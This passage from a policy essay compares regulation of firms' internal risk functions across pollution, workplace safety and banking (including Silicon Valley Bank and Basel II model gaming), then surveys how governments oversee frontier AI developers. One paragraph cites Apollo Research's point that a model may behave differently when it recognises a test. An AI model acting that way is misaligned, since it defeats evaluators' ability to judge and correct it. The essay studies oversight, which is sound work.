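Alternatively, plants in other states may have caught up. Consultants and parent companies carry good ideas across state lines, for example from a plant in Massachusetts to a sister plant in Ohio. The gap would then close even though the planning states had kept their gains. A regulator deciding whether to keep such a law would need to know whether releases had stopped falling in the planning states or started falling faster elsewhere.

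Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found evidence of such spillovers. She followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 and looked at a wider set of state pollution-prevention programmes, including free technical advice, educational visits, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for failing to report releases. The average plant released 39% less after its state adopted a programme, but she attributed only about 12 percentage points of that drop to the programmes after allowing for differences between plants, industries and years.

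Releases fell by about 24% in states that started their programmes before the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, and by about 5% in later adopters. The keenest states may have run better programmes, or plants in the later states may have already learned from the others. Bui also estimates that the federal act cut releases by 65 to 76%. That is hard to believe, because the act applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected plants to compare, and she had only two years of data from before it.

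Advice and education reduced releases more than anything else the states tried. This complicates the usual case for management-based rules, which assumes that a firm knows more about its own hazards than the regulator does. A plant's staff know their own machines, but they may not know that another plant has replaced a solvent with water. If they don't, a duty to plan achieves little unless someone also tells them what is possible. The theory of crowding in usually concerns motives, but outside help can also strengthen a firm's risk staff by adding to their knowledge.

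Penalties for not reporting mostly had no effect, except for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees were followed by higher reported releases, which Bui thinks could reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution. Both results point to a weakness in all these studies. Plants estimate and report their own releases, and regulators can't check most of the figures.

Reporting thresholds can make a plant's pollution appear to fall more than it has. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a set amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting the chemical, and its recorded releases drop to zero. Planning could produce many small changes like this, because a planner who reviews every chemical will notice which ones are just above the threshold. Better planning could also raise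 the reported figures, just as better auditing can raise a company's count of its own spills. The reports alone don't show which error is larger.

Coglianese and Nash brought researchers and policymakers together at Harvard to review evidence of this kind. They classify strategies by whether a government or a private body, such as a trade association, uses them, and by whether they require or only encourage better management. Car makers that make their suppliers adopt an environmental management system, for example, are using a private mandate. After considering four empirical studies, they concluded that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for these strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The EPA and the American Chemistry Council, a trade association that requires its members to run a management system, helped pay for the work, though neither had much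 reason to want so cautious a conclusion.

Part of their explanation is that firms differ in what their managers want. At their workshop, Robert Kagan of the University of California, Berkeley, described a study of pulp and paper mills in four countries that sorted managers into five types, from "true believers", who looked for improvements beyond what the law required, to laggards, who resisted even their basic legal duties. A planning rule adds little for true believers, and laggards will write the plan and ignore it. It probably helps most at firms in between, which are willing to act on a good idea but unlikely to look for one. A government can't tell in advance how many of its firms are like this, which is a good reason not to rely on planning alone.

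Later safety evidence from California supports the same conclusion. Practice citations may have reduced injuries, but they were few, and the state never tried regulating without its rules on particular hazards. If an agency relied wholly on employers' programmes, workers and small employers would also lose the practical information that detailed rules give them.

### What inspectors have to examine

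Mendeloff and colleagues blame the rule's small effect mainly on the way Cal/OSHA enforced it. Agency leaders told them that inspectors often asked for the written document and went no further. In comments published by Insurance Journal (2012), Mendeloff said that enforcement had often seemed to allow "a superficial compliance". After citing a workplace for a missing document, inspectors were much less likely to find it missing on later visits. But on first visits they found it missing about as often in 2007 as in 1993, so compliance was spreading mainly among the employers that inspectors reached.

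Under the agency's own manual, inspectors were supposed to do much more. They were to find out whether workers knew who ran the programme, whether anyone had used it to raise a hazard, whether investigations found the causes of injuries, and whether training had made workers act more safely. These are reasonable tests of an internal risk function. But agency policy was also not to cite firms for breaching the specific duties unless at least one breach was serious, and the agency used the number of inspections as a measure of productivity. An inspector who spent an extra afternoon interviewing machine operators would often find nothing she could cite, and would complete one fewer inspection.

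The RAND researchers suggest starting from the hazard instead. An inspector who finds a press without its guard would cite the violation as usual, then ask how the employer's programme had allowed it. If the last hazard survey doesn't mention the guard, whoever did the survey may have lacked the skill or the time. If the survey lists the missing guard and nobody replaced it, the risk staff did their job and a manager overruled or ignored them. If there was no survey, the employer has a written programme but isn't carrying it out. Each case needs a different remedy, and an inspector who only reads the programme document, or only orders the guard replaced, won't learn which one applies.

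This also makes the programme harder to fake, because the inspector tests it against something she has seen for herself. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's national safety regulator, work in much this way, using the risk assessment that the law requires of every employer. Because the method starts from hazards that are visible on the day or injuries that have already happened, it suits a factory with frequent small accidents better than a chemical plant, where accidents are rare. At a chemical plant, an inspector would need to use near misses or test the staff with invented faults.

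It would also take more time. If each visit took half as long again, an agency that now makes 9,000 inspections a year could make only 6,000, and each would have to prevent 50% more injuries to keep the total the same. The RAND team hoped the longer inspections might do this, because earlier studies had mostly found that the effect of a penalty wore off within a year or two, while a better safety programme could become part of a firm's routine. They called this plausible but far from certain. Johnson and colleagues later counted injuries over five years, and their result suggests that ordinary inspections may have more lasting effects than the RAND team assumed. If so, the slower method would have to prevent even more injuries to match them.

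Inspectors would also have to judge programmes more consistently. Among Cal/OSHA inspectors with more than 30 inspections outside construction, those at the 25th percentile cited 0.32 violations of the prevention rule per inspection, and those at the 75th percentile cited 0.56. Newer inspectors cited fewer. Some of this variation must reflect the workplaces they visited, but an employer's result evidently depended partly on which inspector came. Cal/OSHA could drop its policy on minor failures with a memo, but teaching several hundred people to recognise a safety programme that works would take years.

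## Can regulators judge and correct a firm's risk management? Evidence from banking

American bank supervisors have been trying to recognise good risk management for about thirty years. According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), supervisors used to examine a bank about once a year and judge the quality of its loans on that date. As financial products changed faster, a bank could take on large new risks between visits. In 1995 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that they would also assess how banks managed their risks. Supervisors now meet a bank's managers often, read its internal reports and compare its methods with those of other banks.

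### Ratings, findings and penalties

Supervisors give each bank confidential ratings from 1 (best) to 5. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2026) uses the CAMELS system, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Five of these six components mostly describe the bank's finances. A weak internal risk function mainly affects the management rating, at least until it causes losses.

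Suppose examiners find that a bank's model of its losses from rising interest rates has gone unchecked for three years. They can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) or, if the problem is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). The bank then writes a plan with a timetable, which supervisors approve and monitor. If the bank is too slow, they can have it sign a memorandum of understanding. After that they can issue a public order, fine the bank, or stop it from growing, paying dividends or buying other banks. This sequence resembles responsive regulation's enforcement pyramid, in which responses escalate from advice to loss of licence.

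Supervisors generally keep secret the steps they take before a public order, so depositors and investors may not hear about a problem until the order appears. Until then, a bank's fear of bad publicity does little to support its risk staff. The secrecy also forces researchers to look for indirect evidence of what supervisors achieve.

Hirtle and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and others that found persistent differences between state and federal supervisors' ratings of commercial banks. They also cite Rezende, who found that banks that switch between state and national charters, and so change supervisors, typically get a better rating from the new one. Changing supervisors doesn't make a bank safer, so a rating must partly depend on who gives it, as citations did among Cal/OSHA's inspectors.

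### Banks that see more of their supervisors

Supervisors spend more time on risky banks. Those with the three worst ratings get two to three times as many hours as highly rated ones, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose borders have not changed since 1913, although banks have grown very unevenly since then. In December 2014 the largest bank holding company (a company that owns banks) in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would be among the most important in St Louis but much less important in New York.

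Each district's supervisors concentrate on their largest banks. Using staff time records from 2006 to 2014, the researchers found that a district's top banks, roughly the five largest, received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and risk would predict. They then matched each top bank with two similar banks that weren't among the largest in their own districts, and compared the two groups from 1991 to 2014. The giant banks had no match, so the comparison included only top banks with under $100 billion of assets.

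The closely supervised banks had about 25% fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. They were as profitable as the other banks and grew at least as fast. The gap in risk widened when the industry was doing badly, which is when a bank failure does the most damage. The evidence is stronger for earnings than for bad loans, where the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Share prices also suggest that the closely supervised banks were safer, but less clearly.

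The two groups had similar capital ratios. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. A regulator who checked only whether banks had enough capital would have seen no difference between the groups. The closely supervised banks were safer because their loans and earnings were steadier.

A bank that is the largest in its area may have other advantages, such as loyal depositors, that make it steadier. The researchers matched banks on their share of local deposits and, in another version, on their market value relative to book value, but they concede that they can't rule out this explanation. They could also measure only how many hours supervision took, not how good it was.

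They also can't show how supervision lowered risk. One explanation they suggest is that it gives a bank's own risk managers more weight in internal arguments, as Parker's theory of meta-regulation predicts. Supervisors might also discourage risky loans directly. Either would reduce bad loans, but only the first would leave the bank with a stronger internal risk function after the supervisors left.

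### When the supervisors left

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies a case in which many American savings and loan associations, which mostly lent money for homes, lost nearly all their supervisors. In September 1983 the regional office that supervised the associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions. In the later years of the crisis that followed, three institutions per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

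The move had nothing to do with how the institutions were doing. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and a powerful Arkansas senator had helped block the move until he died. The rules on capital and permitted investments stayed the same as elsewhere, so the effects of the change in staffing can be separated from the effects of changes in the law.

By the end of 1985, institutions in the district had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than institutions elsewhere. They also grew 15 to 21% faster. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly compared with those of other institutions, which made them appear to be getting safer. But the rise came from accounting items, such as goodwill and losses they had put off recording, and without these their ratios fell by about one percentage point.

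Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri to test whether the region's oil boom and bust explained the rise in risk. Neither state produced much oil, but Missouri kept its supervisors, and risk rose more in Arkansas. They also found no rise in risk at similar commercial banks in the same district, which answered to other supervisors. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Staff made more than 500 criminal referrals, largely because of what the visitors found, and the growth in risky investments stopped.

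Using what they call a naive calculation, Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervisors, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Failed institutions in the district were also about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the legal capital minimum a year before they failed, which suggests that nobody was closing them in time. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusions.

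This is strong evidence that supervision restrains banks, but it also suggests that supervision may not build controls that last. The institutions had been supervised for decades, yet they took more risk soon after their supervisors left. However, Congress had only recently allowed many of their investments, so they may have had no risk staff who understood the new investments. Modern supervisors also spend much more time on internal controls. A similar loss of supervisors today might do less damage, though no study shows this.

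Both studies come from Federal Reserve economists, whose employer has an interest in showing that supervision works. Kandrac and Schlusche's result is the more convincing of the two because they studied an agency other than the Fed, and their checks against other banks would be hard to pass by choosing convenient data.

### Risk officers with more authority

Neither study looked at banks' internal risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure them from the annual reports and other public filings of 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the six parts of their index concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the company.

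| Part of the index | What counts | Average, 1995 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The company has a chief risk officer | 81% of cases |
| Rank | The chief risk officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| Pay rank | The chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| Relative pay | The chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's | 31% of the chief executive's pay |
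| Board experience | An independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% of cases |
| Board activity | The committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six parts with a statistical method that sets the weights from how the parts vary together, so the weights don't depend on their opinions. The index is still a rough measure. Companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, so in most cases they had to estimate the risk officer's pay. An officer can also have a high rank and salary without much influence over traders.

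The study measured risk as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. For companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index, this fall was about 5% smaller, or 13% smaller when each company was compared with itself over time. That would reduce a typical fall to roughly 4.1 to 4.4%. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but this result disappeared after a fuller adjustment for company size.

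A strong risk function may not cause the lower risk. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and respect its risk staff, in which case forcing a reckless bank to promote its risk officer would achieve less than these figures suggest. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks in the following years and did not strengthen them any faster, so the bad experience apparently did little to change how they were run.

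Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any lasting difference in culture, but not changes of mood, as when a frightened board cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that changes of mood can't explain the whole result, though they admit that the effect of mood is very hard to separate from the effect of risk management.

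Some parts of the index reveal little. In 1994, 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer, and by 2008, as the banking system was collapsing, all of them did. A supervisor who checked only whether a bank had one would therefore have learned nothing that year. Even in 2009, only 43.5% of the companies had a chief risk officer among their five best-paid executives. As critics of symbolic compliance would expect, more companies had created the position than had given it authority.

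### When the bank's own model sets its capital

Before 2007, German banks followed Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, which required them to hold 8% capital against a loan to a company, whether the company was very safe or shaky. Vikrant Vig explains in IMFS's *Visiting Scholar Vikrant Vig about banking regulation and the size of banks* that such a flat charge penalises banks for holding very safe assets. Basel I's successor, Basel II, let a bank's own risk staff calculate its legal capital requirement, using internal models approved by its supervisor.

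For a loan to a company, the main inputs are the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, the share of the loan that the bank would then lose, and the time until repayment. The formula estimates how many such borrowers would default in a year so bad that it happens once in a thousand. It subtracts the defaults expected in an average year, which the bank has to cover separately, multiplies by the share lost, and adds something for longer loans:

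capital = (bad-year default rate − expected default rate) × share lost × adjustment for maturity

Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans with two and a half years to run, a true default probability of 1.5%, and a 45% loss on any loan that defaults. The default rate in a bad year is then 16.9% and the maturity adjustment is 1.22, so the bank needs capital of (0.169 − 0.015) × 0.45 × 1.22, or about 8.4% of the loans.

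| Default probability the bank reports | Default rate in a very bad year | Capital required on €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the true figure) | 16.9% | €8.4 million |
| 1.0% | 14.0% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | €5.6 million |

By reporting 0.5%, the bank cuts its requirement by a third. It could lend about 50% more with the same capital, and the extra loans would be as risky as the existing ones. An error of one percentage point is easy to hide, because a bank with 200 such borrowers would expect three defaults a year instead of one, and a few good years would make either figure look right.

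In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig used the German central bank's records of individual loans to study what happened when banks switched to the model-based approach. They compared loans under this approach with loans that stayed under the old one. The banks' models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, the same range as in the table. Loans under the model-based approach had higher defaults and losses, even though they carried lower capital requirements.

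The period included the financial crisis, so models built in good faith might also have predicted too few defaults. But the banks charged higher interest on loans whose risk their models understated, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew the true risk. A later version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

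This suggests that a regulator can distort the internal risk function's work by using it to set capital requirements. Banks needed many more skilled modellers for Basel II, which would count as crowding in on any measure of staff or spending. But a modeller who raised an estimate from 0.5% to 1.5% would now also raise the bank's capital requirement by half, which gave managers a new reason to prefer the lower figure. Supervisors had to approve the models but evidently didn't catch the bias. The German evidence supports Black's argument that regulators before the crisis trusted firms' own systems too much.

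A summary of the research published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. It also argues that little can be expected from Basel III, the next agreement, which kept the models and added complexity. However, Basel III now sets a floor, so a bank's models can't reduce its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. For a bank whose whole business looked like the example above, where the standard method requires €8 million, the floor would be €5.8 million. The bank that reported 0.5% would have to add only about €200,000 of capital for each €100 million of loans.

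### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that mostly served technology companies, failed in March 2023 after its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and it relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of the bank seven weeks later. Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement and wrote that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

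Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses. In May 2022 they issued findings about the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit. By the time the bank failed it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. It also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, which any outsider could have checked.

Silicon Valley Bank had its own limits on interest-rate risk and had breached them on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed an assumption in its model instead of reducing the risk. Suppose, in a simplified example, that a bank has $100 billion in bonds, which lose 6% of their value if interest rates rise by one percentage point. It pays depositors less than the market rate, so the longer they leave their money, the more it gains when rates rise. If the model assumes that deposits stay for two years, the gain is about $2 billion and the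 net loss about $4 billion. If it assumes five years, the net loss falls to about $1 billion. Changing the assumption from two years to five would therefore bring the bank within a $3 billion limit, even if it sold no bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind when it assumed that its deposits would stay longer. Barr's team found little to support the assumption, since the deposits had arrived recently and rising rates usually make customers move money sooner. The managers in Germany gained from a low estimate because it reduced a legal requirement, but Silicon Valley Bank's managers preferred to change the model even though the limit was the bank's own.

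Examiners noted problems with how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding about it until November 2022. In August 2022 they lowered their rating of the bank's governance and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, which they had not delivered when the bank failed seven months later. When the Federal Reserve announced the results of its review, it said that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little to make it fix the ones they found.

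Supervisors were slow for several reasons. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which brought it under stricter rules and a new supervisory team that took time to make its own assessment. Supervisors also sought consensus and kept collecting evidence. Staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them.

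From this, Barr concluded that a shift in supervisory policy under earlier leaders had weakened supervision. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the anonymous blog bankregblog, describes the review's conclusions about this shift as its most interesting but also its most nebulous. Supervisors who had acted too late had an obvious reason to blame the policy. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, also objected that the review was essentially the work of a single board member. The delays are well documented, but it is uncertain how much of them the policy caused.

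The supervisors judged the bank's risk management fairly well. About ten months before the bank failed, they correctly identified weaknesses in its oversight, risk programme and internal audit. They were much worse at making the bank correct these problems and at connecting them to the bonds that brought it down.

### From process to material financial risk

Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and drew a different lesson. That November, the Federal Reserve issued new operating principles instructing its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. According to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *Fed Issues New Principles To Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025), examiners should not devote "excessive attention" to processes, procedures and documentation that pose no such risk. For smaller problems, they should make observations, which a bank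 is free to ignore.

The Federal Reserve (2025) quoted Bowman in its announcement of the principles as saying that the new approach is "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it. The updated version, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), says that supervisors should identify significant threats as early as possible and get banks to deal with them promptly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), judged that the update favours the banks on balance.

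In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) put similar ideas into a binding rule. According to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material Financial Risks*, the rule distinguishes three kinds of criticism that examiners can make.

| Criticism | What examiners must show | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | A departure from prudent standards that has materially harmed the bank or is likely to, or that poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Comply with any enforcement order |
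| Matter requiring attention | A departure that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or an actual breach of banking law | Correct the problem |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that falls short of this | Nothing |

The rule gives no numbers for "likely" or "material", but examiners must support their judgments with objective facts. They may apply a lower threshold to riskier banks. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency For Supervisory And Enforcement Activities* notes that the rule's definition of financial harm corresponds to every part of the CAMELS rating except management. Bad management can still justify a finding, but only if examiners can connect it to possible losses.

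Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports the change. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, but supervisors had made none about its interest-rate risk until four months earlier. Examiners might have acted sooner if they had spent less time on governance documents and more on the bank's bonds. Clear criticisms are also easier for a bank to act on, and supporters of the rule argue that limiting examiners' discretion makes supervision less arbitrary. With fewer minor findings to answer, a bank's risk staff would have more time to look for dangerous loans.

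The same case also provides the main argument against the rule. Silicon Valley Bank's weak risk management was already visible in early 2022, when the bank was profitable and met its capital requirements. An examiner who objected to a change like the bank's new deposit assumption of April 2022 would now have to show that it could reasonably be expected to cause material harm. With rates rising quickly, a good examiner could probably have done so. But the bank's supervisors were slow partly because they kept collecting evidence, and a rule that demands more evidence gives a hesitant supervisor another reason to wait.

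The new rules also affect who wins arguments inside a bank. If supervisors have issued a matter requiring attention, a risk manager who wants to replace a doubtful model can tell her colleagues that supervisors require it. An observation gives her a much weaker argument. Ebrima Sanneh (2026) reports in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (American Banker) that the rule leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing their risks. That may work well at a cautious bank, but British retail finance is a less hopeful precedent, because most firms there waited for the regulator to escalate.

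Federal Reserve examiners will also rely more on banks' internal auditors. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*, if a bank's internal audit is rated satisfactory and confirms that the bank has fixed a problem, examiners should normally close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, though they can still monitor the bank afterwards. This is close to pure meta-regulation, and it makes internal audit more important within the bank. But it also gives managers a reason to press auditors to approve a fix early, much as Basel II did with the modellers. The arrangement depends on supervisors rating internal audit correctly, and at Silicon Valley Bank they formally criticised it only ten months before the bank failed.

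The principles also seem to put pressure on examiners to criticise less. Starling, a company that follows bank supervision, notes that the 2026 update encourages banks to report Federal Reserve staff who fail to follow the principles. A bank has reason to complain about an examiner who criticises too much, but not about one who misses a problem.

These changes will make some of the usual measures less useful. Kyle Campbell's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (American Banker, 2026) reports that supervisors considered about 80% of banks with over $100 billion of assets well managed, up sharply from 2024. The Federal Reserve had changed its rating system since then. Large banks get separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and a bank can now count as well managed with one of the three rated deficient, as long as that rating isn't at the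 lowest level. In August 2022, seven months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, governance was the only one of the three that supervisors rated deficient there, so the bank would have counted as well managed under the new system.

Supervisors are also visiting some banks less often. Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) explains that since September 2026 well-rated banks with up to $6 billion of assets, rather than $3 billion as before, have qualified for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12. To qualify, a bank needs a good management rating, so examiners' opinion of its risk controls affects how often they examine it.

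This change could help settle part of the argument. Rezende and Wu, cited by Hirtle and colleagues, studied banks with different required examination schedules and found that banks examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses. Researchers could now compare well-rated banks just below $6 billion with similar ones just above it. Besides bad loans, they should track the number of risk staff at each bank and how often managers overrule them, because bad loans may not appear until several years after risk staff start to lose influence.

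## What governments now check inside frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. No government supervises them as closely as American examiners supervise banks. By December 2026, several governments were testing these companies' models or collecting their safety documents. Outsiders had begun to study how the companies' risk staff work, but most of these outsiders were private groups that the companies had chosen.

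Suppose a developer's testers fail to notice that a new model can break into a bank's network. An outsider who tests the model may discover this, and one who reads the developer's documents will learn that the developer promised to test for hacking. To find out why the testers missed it, someone has to examine the developer's internal risk function, for example by asking how long managers gave the testers and whether anyone would have delayed the release over a bad result.

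### Testing the model

An AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. Britain set up the first one in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. In August 2026 OpenAI described hacking exercises that the institute had run on OpenAI's models. The institute left the internet connected so that the models could look for their own tools, as a real attacker would. The exercises also ran without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, to measure the models' underlying skill. Such results show what a model can do, but not whether OpenAI's own staff had already found that ability or what they would do about it.

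The British institute has no statutory power over how developers govern themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government created the institute but chose not to regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so by mid-2025. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill.

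The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements with developers to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. A developer could stop cooperating without breaking any law, though it would lose some goodwill.

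The US government can still stop a model by other means. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models for nearly three weeks, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The government was responding to the models' capabilities, so the episode gave Anthropic's competitors little reason to improve their risk staff.

Also in June, the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials finished the scheme's rules in August but did not publish them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the rules cover anything besides the models.

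Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alerts. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, sells this kind of evaluation and would gain from deeper access. But its first two points also apply to a chemical plant, where an inspector learns little about safety by testing the product.

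### Reading the documents

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

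The Commission can now demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, and its access may include source code. It can make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

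A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission approved in 2025. One commitment in the Code requires signatories to say who oversees systemic risk at board level, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that the whole process is adequate. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

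They must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's suggested signs include staff being able to challenge decisions about risk and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. These signs are more direct evidence than Ellul and Yerramilli had for banks, where they could only infer risk officers' authority from rank and pay. However, a company that writes its own survey can probably get the answers it wants.

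The Commission will learn most of this from documents. Before it demands access to a model, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. This is the nearest equivalent in AI law to a bank examiner's meeting with managers. The Commission could probably also use its information powers to ask for the staff surveys, or for the record of a release that risk staff had opposed. These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission uses them. The Code also does not bind every developer, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

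*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that the European rules are weakest for models a company uses only internally. A developer has to submit a detailed report when it puts a model on the market. For a model it keeps in-house, the main document is its own general safety framework, which describes the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The developer also decides whether a change to the model is big enough to require a new assessment.

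Three American states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so the law resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the state does not approve the framework in advance. Developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

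The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales. Kwon and Casper also note that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. It requires developers to register with the state, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The act also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor. That may bring in examiners used to judging a firm's risk controls, although bank examiners had trouble acting on their judgments at Silicon Valley Bank.

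One document can serve several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to meet the baseline requirements of both the California law and the European Code. This saves effort and lets regulators on two continents hold the company to the same promises. But a regulator can't learn from the document whether the people it describes have any influence.

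### Laws and pledges on outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of developers every year from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists Illinois as the only state that requires safety audits, and says other state laws require transparency plans and incident reports. The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors read the developer's files or watch its staff at work. California's experience with workplace safety programmes suggests that many will only read the files.

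Two California laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process to validate auditors. This partly addresses Coglianese and Lazer's worry about lenient private auditors. But validation doesn't give auditors a right of access, so even a well-qualified auditor can assess only the material they are given.

The White House also endorsed outside auditors, without making them compulsory. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control:

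- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes what they find.

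The accord's four layers resemble the way a large bank organises its own risk function, and they concern whether controls work rather than whether documents describe them. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and none of the layers includes a report to the government. The president called the approach "self-policing". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree standards, which Crowell & Moring think could raise antitrust concerns.

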